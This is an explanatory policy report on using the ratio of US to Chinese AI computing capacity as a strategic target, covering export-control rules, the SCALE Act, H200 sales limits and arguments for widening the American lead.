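# Compute ratios between rival AI powers as a strategic goal

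## What a compute ratio is and where the idea came from

A compute ratio is one country's capacity for AI computing divided by another's. If the United States has ten times as much as China, the ratio is 10 to 1. Some American politicians and analysts want the US government to set a target ratio and hold China to it, mainly by controlling sales of advanced chips. Nearly all the writing on the subject concerns these two countries.

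"Compute" means the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training or running one mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many thousands at once. Data centres link thousands of these chips to work on a single job. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market, and compute is usually compared using its H100, H200 and B300 chips, listed here from oldest to newest.

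Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Researchers first run experiments, many of which fail, to learn which designs deserve a full training run. Once the model is finished, answering each user's question takes more computing, so the amount needed grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. A country short of chips can still do one of these things well, but it has to take the chips from the others. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described persistent bottlenecks in running and deploying models in China, even after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with models that needed less computing.

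AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) defines a country's total compute as its stock of AI chips weighted by the effectiveness of each. If a country has n₁ chips of effectiveness e₁, n₂ of effectiveness e₂ and so on, its total is n₁e₁ + n₂e₂ + …, and the ratio is the American total divided by the Chinese one. Chips can be added up this way because they can share work. *Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), notes that a buyer who cannot get the best GPUs can make up much of the difference with a larger number of weaker ones. A government that tracks only the quality of the best chip its rival can buy will therefore miss the effect of quantity.

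### Stocks, sales and gaps

The compute ratio compares two countries' installed bases, meaning all the AI chips each has in working use at a given date. People sometimes quote the ratio of yearly sales or the absolute gap between the countries instead, and one of these measures can rise while another falls.

In an invented example, the United States starts with 10 million B300 equivalents and China with 1 million. (A mix of chips is counted in B300 equivalents by finding the number of Nvidia B300s with the same total processing speed.) Each year the United States adds 5 million and China adds 2.5 million, and no chips wear out.

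| | US installed base (millions) | China's installed base (millions) | Ratio | Gap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 9 |
| After one year | 15 | 3.5 | 4.3 to 1 | 11.5 |
| After two years | 20 | 6 | 3.3 to 1 | 14 |
| After three years | 25 | 8.5 | 2.9 to 1 | 16.5 |

The United States starts with ten times China's compute, and its chip sales are twice China's every year. The ratio of installed bases falls by more than half in the first year and then moves toward 2 to 1 as new chips outnumber the old. After three years, China has gone from a tenth of American compute to a third. The absolute gap has nearly doubled over the same period, so an official who watched only the gap would report a growing American lead. The ratio would stay at 10 to 1 only if China added half a million units a year, a tenth of what the United States adds.

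American policy already includes a sales ratio. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers buy. AI Frontiers estimated that America's installed base was then 9 to 12 times China's and that the rules could allow sales of as many as 2 million chips to China, and it judged the limit too generous. A 2 to 1 ratio in sales cannot by itself maintain a ratio of about 10 to 1 in installed bases, though the limit applies only to the ageing H200, so American purchases of newer chips would slow the decline.

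### From a lead of generations to the largest possible lead

The US government tries to limit China's side of the ratio through export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Before 2022, according to AI Frontiers, American policymakers generally sought only to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, it withheld only a limited set of the newest manufacturing machines and singled out particular companies as security threats.

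In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the old "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States had to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment followed within weeks.

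Neither doctrine set a target ratio. A two-generation lead refers to the best chips each side can get, not how many it has, and "as large as possible" isn't a specific number. In practice, according to AI Frontiers, Biden's officials set a fixed limit on chip performance and lowered it over time, so that more and more of China's imports exceeded it. Chinese companies could still buy as many chips below the limit as they could pay for.

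### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the first attempt to ration compute by country. In *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, Winter-Levy (2025) traces the rule to a worry that Chinese firms might get around export controls through third countries, either by renting chips in foreign data centres over a network (remote access) or by setting up shell companies in places that could still import them. From 2023 Washington had required licences for sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and each deal took months of negotiation. In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, Hmaidi and Chang interpret the new rule as a move from policing named buyers and uses toward quotas for whole countries.

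The rule sorted the world into three tiers. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's copy of the legal text, lists 18 allies in the first tier, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, that could buy chips almost without limit. China, Russia and the other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third tier and faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows why it should not. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen. The rule split the European Union, with 10 members in the first tier and 17 in the middle tier.

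Each middle-tier country received an allocation of chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. The export rules use TPP to measure a chip's speed, multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8), and the allocation comes to just under 50,000 H100s. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its country's allocation doubled. BIS would reject further applications once a country had used up its allocation.

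Because the cap was set in TPP, it allowed fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS calculated that the same allocation would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,000 of the still faster GB300s. A cap on the number of chips instead loosens as chips improve. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) warned the Commerce Secretary of this after reports that year of a deal to send the Emirates 500,000 advanced chips a year, and asked for limits in aggregate computing power. But a fixed TPP cap is not a ratio either, because each country's allowance shrinks every year relative to the growing American total.

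The rule did use true ratios for the large cloud companies. An American firm such as Microsoft or Amazon could obtain a standing permission to build data centres in most of the world, on three conditions:

- at least 50% of its AI computing power stayed in the United States;
- no more than 25% went outside the United States and the 18 allies;
- no more than 7% went to any single country outside that group.

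These shares applied to each company's own chips, measured in TPP, and required little change overall. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the United States already held more than half of AI data-centre capacity, and more than three quarters together with the allies. The 7% limit was more restrictive. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and was likely to exceed the limit.

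Companies from the middle tier could apply for their own allocations, separate from their country's. The allocation per company in each country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million, or about 320,000 H100s, in 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence and did not count against the national cap.

ITIF had criticized the draft scheme because a chip company knows its own orders but not its competitors', so it could not tell when a country had reached its cap. ITIF gave the example of a country that may import 25,000 GPUs when three American companies each apply to ship 10,000. It asked which company would lose out, and whether one company could shut out the others by signing a contract for all 25,000 before shipping any. The only remedy ITIF could see was for a government office to review and add up every sale in the industry, which it thought would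 be far too burdensome.

BIS had taken on much of that job. Under the rule, the agency totalled the TPP it licensed to each country, and every application had to state its TPP and include a purchase order. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* carried a dashboard of each country's allocation and the amount licensed so far. BIS did not count sales to companies with a standing permission, so it did not have to total the largest buyers' purchases. Defenders of the rule also thought the old system was worse. Winter-Levy described the rule as an effort to replace laborious case-by-case licences with bulk approval, though he warned that avoiding long delays would take competent administration. When critics complained that rationed countries would simply buy Chinese chips, officials replied that China could not yet meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone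 export many.

A seller can use a dashboard to see how much room is left under a cap, but not to see which of ITIF's three companies will get the last 5,000 chips. That would presumably have depended on the order in which BIS decided their applications. The rule described each cap as a "cumulative installed base", but BIS made the count easier by adding up only the licences it granted from 2025 onward and ignoring every chip that had arrived earlier. Counting licences could not work for China, which also gets chips from its own factories and from smugglers.

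The ledger was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officers not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. It did not give trouble with counting as a reason. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a law firm's note on the chip rules of January 2026, observed that the government had still not formally repealed the rule. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a new draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws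 Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

One part of the rule still had support after the rule ended. At a Senate hearing on 4 June 2025, Senator Chris Coons complained that the administration had dropped a requirement to keep more than half of AI compute in America. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed that "more than 50% of compute must be on our shores", according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. He cited the deal with the Emirates, under which a large purchase of chips had to come with investment in American data centres for an equal number of chips. The following month Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made the narrower request that the replacement rule encourage companies to keep most of the computing they use to train frontier models in America.

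Lutnick's words suggest a national goal of holding over half of the world's AI compute, though he did not specify what the half referred to. The Diffusion Rule had set 50% for each American company. Even a national goal would allow a wide range of ratios between American and Chinese compute. If the United States held 51% of the world's compute, China could hold 5%, a ratio of about 10 to 1, or 45%, a ratio barely above 1 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar has proposed a much tighter target, which would limit China's total to a tenth of American compute.

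Estimates from late 2026 put the ratio of US to Chinese compute between about 7 to 1 and about 11 to 1, depending on what the analyst counts. The main proposals for US policy are to cap China's compute at a fixed share of America's, to make the gap as wide as possible, to agree on ratios with Beijing, and to sell chips freely, which its supporters favor because they think limits backfire.

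## The case for capping China's compute at a fixed share

Supporters of capping China's compute at a fixed share of America's argue that enough weaker chips can make up for a lack of the best ones. Nvidia has replaced the H200 with the faster Blackwell generation, but AI Frontiers pointed out in April 2026 that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still ran on H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by then. With enough of them, Chinese developers might be able to train and run models that compete with American ones. Supporters of a cap therefore want policy to limit China's total compute as well as the quality of each chip.

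They do not want to end sales, though. Exports earn money for American chipmakers, and a Chinese developer who builds on American hardware has less reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. A cap defined as a share leaves room for some exports, because the ceiling rises as America's own stock grows. The room in any year is:

room for sales = (s × U) − C − P

Here s is the permitted share, U is America's installed base at the end of the year, C is the compute China already has, and P is what China adds from other sources, mainly its own factories. In the invented example used earlier, the United States grows from 10 million to 15 million B300 equivalents in a year and China starts with 1 million. Suppose China's factories add another 200,000. American proposals range from 8 to 1 to 20 to 1, and they give very different results:

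| Target ratio | China's permitted share | Ceiling (millions) | Room for American sales (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 12.5% | 1.88 | 0.68 |
| 9 to 1 | 11.1% | 1.67 | 0.47 |
| 10 to 1 | 10% | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 20 to 1 | 5% | 0.75 | none (0.45 over) |

Moving the target from 10 to 1 to 8 to 1 more than doubles the permitted sales. At 10 to 1, the cap allows China to add compute only because the American base grew. If that base had stayed at 10 million, China would have been at the cap before the year began. Washington also does not directly control Chinese production, P. If Chinese factories made 500,000 units instead of 200,000, American companies could sell nothing under a 10% cap, and any further Chinese output would exceed the cap even with no American exports.

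So even someone who accepts that totals are the right target, which some analysts dispute, needs a reason for choosing one number over another.

### Moolenaar's 10%

In August 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican and chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He proposed limiting both the quality of the chips American companies could sell to China and China's total compute.

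The quality limit is a rolling technical threshold, which moves with the best chip China makes in quantity. American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than that one. BIS would compare chips using four measures it already has: TPP, performance density (roughly, speed for a given area of silicon), the speed of data exchange between chips, and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar was arguing against the approach of counting down from the best American chip, as Lutnick had done in defending the sale of Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip to China. American chips improve quickly, so the fourth best can still be well ahead of anything made in China, and every American advance would raise the quality of what China may buy.

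A limit on chip quality alone would allow what Moolenaar called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". He therefore asked for a trigger to keep China's aggregate compute at or below 10% of America's. BIS would approve or refuse each licence according to how much the chips would add to China's total, which the letter defined as China's own production plus the chips sold to it. AI Frontiers describes the plan as a switch that stops sales when the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls below 10 to 1 and resumes them when it rises above.

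Moolenaar would let some chips through because he wanted China to stay dependent on American hardware and thought it would have no viable alternative for the foreseeable future. He cited the Commerce Department's projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. But he thought that chips even moderately better than China's own would hurt American AI developers such as OpenAI and cloud companies such as Microsoft by helping their Chinese competitors. He therefore asked that American buyers get chips before Chinese buyers, and that the quality threshold also apply to chips Chinese users rent from American cloud companies. The cloud companies would log each computing job and block military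 users and anyone trying to train a frontier model.

The letter does not explain why the cap should be 10%. Its production figures put Chinese output at about 1.4% of American output by chip count, which would support a cap of 5% or 20% equally well. The Chinese figure may also be too low, since SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips. A 10% cap roughly matches AI Frontiers' estimate of the ratio in early 2026, so it would keep the balance about where it was then, but Moolenaar did not make that argument. He asked for an "ever-widening gap", which a 10% cap would produce only if the gap is measured as an absolute difference rather than a ratio.

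Both limits would depend on the intelligence agencies' yearly assessment of what China can make, which they would have to hold with at least medium confidence. AI Frontiers doubted that the agencies are suited to this kind of commercial research and warned that a mistaken figure would stand for a year.

### The SCALE Act

On 15 April 2026 Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8306, the Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act, or *SCALE Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill is based on the letter and keeps its two limits, but defines each more precisely. It covers chips and computers in the categories that export rules already control, plus anything the Commerce Secretary adds. It applies to all "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other country under an American arms embargo that the State Department designates.

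A "marginal improvement" means that an exported chip has at most 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip, and Commerce must refuse exports of any chip above that limit. The H200 would exceed it. According to AI Frontiers, the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, the 910C.

A Chinese chip qualifies only if its makers produce it steadily and in large enough numbers to meet 25% of the yearly demand for AI hardware among all companies from the countries of concern. This stops China from raising the limit by unveiling a prototype, but it also makes the limit depend on an estimate of demand, and nobody has a firm one. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) cites two forecasts of Huawei's output of the 910C in 2026: 300,000 from SemiAnalysis and 600,000 from Bloomberg. If demand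 is 2 million chips a year, the number of H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered, the 910C needs output of 500,000 and qualifies only on Bloomberg's forecast. If demand is 3.4 million, the number of American chips for which companies sought licences to sell to China, it needs 850,000 and doesn't qualify on either forecast.

If no Chinese chip qualifies, Commerce must refuse every export application. American companies could therefore sell only after China had become able to supply a quarter of its own needs. This seems to conflict with another of the bill's declared aims, to hold back Chinese chipmakers by "crowding out their domestic markets" with American products, since the ban would apply when those chipmakers were weakest. The rule makes more sense if its purpose is to keep American chips from giving China anything it could not already make. Moolenaar's summary of the bill,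 in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), tends to support this reading, since it describes American companies competing where it is safe, "without enabling breakthroughs that adversaries cannot achieve on their own".

The quality limit also cannot fall from one yearly assessment to the next unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a reduction is needed to meet a specific national security threat. This rule would give chipmakers some certainty about what they could sell. But if Commerce overrated a Chinese chip one year, the inflated limit would carry over, and correcting the error might not count as meeting a specific threat. The rule also seems to conflict with the 25% test. If a Chinese chip qualified in 2028 and its production collapsed in 2029, one clause would require Commerce to refuse all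 applications while another would forbid it to lower the limit, and the bill has no rule for choosing between them.

The bill keeps a cap on total compute, although some commentators wrote that it had dropped the letter's cap in favour of the limit on quality. Section 3(c)(2) imposes a presumption of denial on any licence that would push the total of "adversary AI hardware" above 5% of the AI hardware located in the United States and intended for use there. Moolenaar's summary lists the same test. The cap is softer than the quality limit, because an applicant can try to overcome a presumption, but at 5%, a ratio of 20 to 1, it is much stricter than the letter's 10%. The bill also counts more hardware on the adversary's side: everything installed in any country of concern, plus the chips elsewhere that its companies can reach by remote access.

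Estimates from late 2026 put China's compute alone at about 9% to 14% of America's, so the presumption of denial would cover every sale from the day the limit took effect. Sales under the 110% limit would have to wait until American growth had roughly halved China's share. Even then, a company would have to certify that its exports of a chip were no more than half of its American sales, a condition that Moolenaar took from the January 2026 rule. The bill's numbers are all ceilings on what Commerce may allow, and the bill does not oblige the department to approve any sale.

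The bill does not explain how it arrived at 110%, 25% or 5%. Its stated policy is to prevent any adversary from reaching an amount of hardware that "approaches parity" with America's, but a country with a third of American compute would arguably still be far from parity. Moolenaar's summary does not explain why he halved his earlier figure either.

A week after he introduced the bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several other export-control bills by 44 votes to none, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). One of them would give the government ten years to prosecute violations. The SCALE Act was still in committee in August, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* page, and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

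### A target just below the current ratio

Two days before Moolenaar introduced his bill, the analysts Phillips-Robins and Tan proposed a looser ratio in AI Frontiers. They assumed the Trump administration wants to sell chips and asked how it could do so without losing America's lead. Like Moolenaar, they would tie the quality of exported chips to that of widely available Chinese chips, but they would aim to match it rather than allow an extra 10%. For total compute, they suggested a ratio of "perhaps around 8 or 9 to 1".

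The article does give a reason for choosing 8 to 1. It estimates that the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and argues that a target slightly below that would permit significant exports without giving China a large step up. This is a reason to move only a short distance from the current ratio, but it doesn't show that the current ratio is the right place to start. The article says that a compute advantage supports more research, lets American companies serve more customers and gives the US government more influence over how AI develops, but these benefits would presumably grow or shrink gradually with the ratio. The article doesn't show that the United States would lose any particular advantage if the ratio fell below 8 to 1.

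The uncertainty about the current ratio is also larger than the proposed change. If the ratio is 12 to 1, a target of 8 to 1 would let China's compute grow by half relative to America's. If it is 9 to 1, a target of 9 to 1 would allow no relative growth, only enough exports to help China keep pace.

Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge that officials will have poor estimates and will have to choose which mistake they would rather make. Officials who mainly fear underestimating China should set a stricter ratio, while those who mainly fear blocking harmless sales by American companies can set a looser one. This seems the most honest account of how a cap is chosen, and it means that two officials with the same data could reasonably choose different caps.

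### Half of American sales

Only one quantity limit of this kind has become law. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026, about five weeks after President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. It moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's similar MI325X both fall below these thresholds, which are fixed rather than tied to what China can make.

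Under the rule's 50% cap, the exporter must show that the combined TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the date the product first went on sale in America to the date of the application.

Each product has its own allowance, so a company that gets a second eligible chip approved can sell more chips in total. Because the count is cumulative, an allowance never shrinks, though it grows very little once American buyers have moved on to newer chips. The cap also excludes China's other compute, whether from Huawei, smugglers or data centres abroad, whereas Moolenaar's caps would limit the total from every source.

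CNAS estimated how many chips this would allow. It started from figures by the research group Epoch AI, which found that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (H100s and H200s) by the end of 2025. The H200 reached the market only in the second quarter of 2024, so CNAS guessed that about 2 million of these were H200s. To find the American portion, it used Epoch AI's survey of AI supercomputers in early 2025, which put 74.4% of the world's AI compute in the United States and 11.5% in countries other than the United States and China. America therefore had roughly 85% of the compute outside China. CNAS assumed that it had bought the same share of H200s:

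2 million × 85% × 50% = 850,000 H200s

AMD's MI325X raised the ceiling to about 890,000 H200 equivalents. If the administration also let companies sell the older eligible chips, including the H100, the ceiling would rise to 2.3 million. CNAS thought this unlikely, because only the H200 and the MI325X fell under both the rule and the 25% tariff that Trump had designed to collect a share of the revenue from them.

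The weakest steps are guessing how many Hoppers were H200s and using a survey of supercomputers to estimate where the H200s were sold. If American buyers took only 70% of them, the ceiling for that chip would drop from 890,000 to 700,000. That would still be large compared with China's own production in 2026, which CNAS put at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s by averaging the SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg forecasts. The full 890,000 would provide about twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre at the time, and nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

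CNAS opposed selling H200s to China, but it conceded that the sales would not necessarily shrink the American lead over time. American compute has been roughly tripling every year. If exports to China stay fixed while that continues, the ratio will widen again after the H200s arrive. CNAS worried that the administration would apply the same policy to newer chips.

McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), works through that case. He takes the 2 million sales to be American rather than worldwide, so by his count the formula would allow about 1 million H200s. Those chips would raise the AI compute China installs in 2026 by 250% over what its own chips would provide. (The CNAS figures imply a similar increase, about 230%.) Applied in 2027 to the GB300, a much faster chip, the formula could allow 2.5 million chips and raise the compute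 China installs that year by more than 1,000%. The same 50% can therefore allow a one-time addition or a much larger increase, depending on which chips are eligible.

McGuire also objected that the rule depends on promises nobody can check. An exporter must certify, among other things, that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. But the industry was short of the high-bandwidth memory that every advanced AI chip needs. CNAS noted that SK Hynix, which makes about 60% of it, had sold its entire output through 2026. McGuire argued that BIS would have to block most or all exports if it took the certification seriously, and the 50% cap would hardly matter. Otherwise, BIS would have little means of proving that a company had lied. He also doubted that anyone could check whether Chinese cloud companies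 were keeping the military off their chips, as the rule requires. He concluded that the United States should sell China no AI chips.

BIS did not explain why it chose half. It wrote that the rule's conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A cap of 30% or 80% would fit that purpose just as well. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, said when he announced the rule that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which is a reason to allow sales but not to choose any particular limit.

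### The 75,000-chip limit and the licences

By March 2026 officials were considering a further limit. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that no Chinese company could buy more than 75,000 H200s, and that AMD's similar chips would count toward the same allowance. A longer version in The Edge Singapore added that Trump's team had earlier set a limit of a million chips for the whole country, and that 75,000 was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted. A limit per buyer keeps any one company from amassing a very large cluster, but it restricts the national total only if there are few buyers, since a dozen companies at the limit would buy 900,000 chips.

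The licences BIS later granted suggest that it adopted some form of this limit. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the agency's normally confidential records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes's *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the buyers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy exactly 75,000 chips from Nvidia, but a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary could each buy another 75,000 from AMD. If the limit was meant to cover each customer's combined purchases from both makers, BIS must have treated the subsidiaries as separate customers.

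The total of 879,000 is close to the ceiling of 890,000 CNAS calculated in January, but the mix of chips is quite different. AMD's licences covered at least 225,000 chips for the two subsidiaries and the ride-hailing company DiDi. Based on the CNAS estimate of AMD's sales, the 50% cap would have allowed only about 41,000 H200 equivalents of the MI325X. AMD may have sold far more in America than CNAS thought, the licences may have covered other AMD models with their own allowances, or BIS may have granted licences beyond the cap and expected to enforce it as the chips shipped.

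The agency had considerable discretion in any case. CNAS had described the rule as a statement of current policy that the administration could change at any time. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved, partly because of Beijing. CNAS reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 was not allowed in, and that the government had told technology companies to buy it only if necessary. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China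 in its latest quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Two days later a new BIS rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule addresses the gap in cloud access that Moolenaar complained about in 2025. Nvidia still had export approval under the January rule when it stopped shipping, so the sales ended because of the company's decision, not the 50% cap.

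## The case for the widest possible gap

A cap set as a share of American compute lets American companies sell more to China as America pulls further ahead. Opponents of a fixed ratio think this gives away an advantage the country has already won. They would refuse to sell China advanced chips whether America's lead in compute were 10 to 1 or 20 to 1.

A cap could give up much of the American lead, because China makes so few chips of its own. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP expected American production of about 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026 and put Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. Suppose the United States starts with 10 million units and China with 1 million, the invented figures used earlier, and each adds its estimated 2026 production every year,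 with Huawei at the top of its range. After three years the United States would have 30.7 million and China 1.5 million, a ratio of about 21 to 1. A 10% cap would let China hold 3.1 million, so American companies could sell it 1.6 million and bring the ratio back down to 10 to 1. The real difference would be smaller, because some American output goes to other countries and China also gets smuggled chips.

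### Who wants the widest gap

David Feith is a former State Department and National Security Council official, now at the Hudson Institute, another think tank. He told the senators that China has excellent engineers and plenty of energy but too little compute, which makes compute its "principal chokepoint". He urged them to pass six bills, four of which would limit China's compute:

- The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on sales of the most capable chips into law and make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it approves sensitive licences.
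- The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they refused, Washington could use its authority over foreign products that rely on American technology.
- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreign users rent through the cloud.
- The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to adopt technical measures that detect smuggling.

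The other two bills deal with the copying of American models and with Chinese equipment in subsidised American chip factories. Feith thought chipmaking equipment might matter most, because chips give China compute today, while the machines let it make its own chips for years.

The testimony is advocacy, and Feith uses smuggling as evidence for two different claims. He cites an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. He treats this as a failure of enforcement, but he also lists smuggling among the signs that controls are "biting". Both can be true, since buyers turn to smugglers when they can't buy chips legally. But heavy smuggling shows only that China wants the chips, and Feith would need other evidence that the controls have kept it far behind.

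*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, measures the lead in months. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. The lead is still growing, and China has no match for a new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. The paper does not propose a compute ratio for either scenario. The title of Pilz and Khan's December 2026 report for IFP, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, likewise gives a direction but no number.

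Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in a wide gap. It competes with Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, and it needs the same scarce chips that China wants to buy. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares that interest. Feith, Pilz and Khan write for think tanks, which don't sell chips or models. Anthropic's stake is a reason to check its argument against evidence from others, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

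### Turning a compute lead into a lasting one

Anthropic and others think the next few years matter most because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. In the full form of recursive self-improvement, AI would do this without human help. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 Rhodium Group note on American technology controls, treats the idea as central to the debate over those controls.

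The argument is that a company with more compute can run more experiments, and so find more ways to get better results from each chip. Once AI models do much of the research, more compute also means more researchers, because the company can run more copies of its best model. Better models then design their successors faster. Anthropic concludes that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead.

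Unlike an ordinary argument for having more chips, the case for the widest possible gap holds that a temporary lead in compute could produce a durable lead in AI. Suppose China matched American compute in 2030, but American models were by then much better at AI research. American companies would keep improving faster, and China could not catch up just by adding chips. On this view, a chip sold to China in 2026 could affect which country stays ahead permanently, so it would be reckless to sell it just because the compute ratio exceeded a target.

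In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Anthropic had warned in June that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, but Scientific American reported that some critics were unconvinced (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

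But faster progress makes a lead permanent only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. If a new model doubles the speed of research but the next advance takes three times as much work, progress slows and the follower can close the gap. The follower may also be able to copy the leader's models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) says the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or train its own on their outputs. He adds that American companies are not on track to secure their models against a foreign government.

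Parrack also estimated that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, since researchers can do only part of the work in parallel. If the two companies started level and kept to those speeds, the American company would after two years reach a point that its rival would need 3.8 years to reach, a lead of 1.8 years even without runaway improvement.

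If self-improvement is gradual in this way, a compute advantage is still worth having, but the case against a cap is weaker. The lead would last only as long as the advantage in chips. No single year would be decisive, so Washington could allow some sales, watch the results and tighten the limit later. The harms from refusing sales would also have more years to build up. Other benefits of compute don't depend on self-improvement. Parrack points out that even if both countries' models were equally good, a country with nine times the chips could run about nine times as many AI workers.

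### Buying time for safety

The other main argument is that a country with a wide lead has time to be careful. Anthropic warns that when Chinese companies are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. A country two years ahead could spend six months on tests and still be a year and a half ahead.

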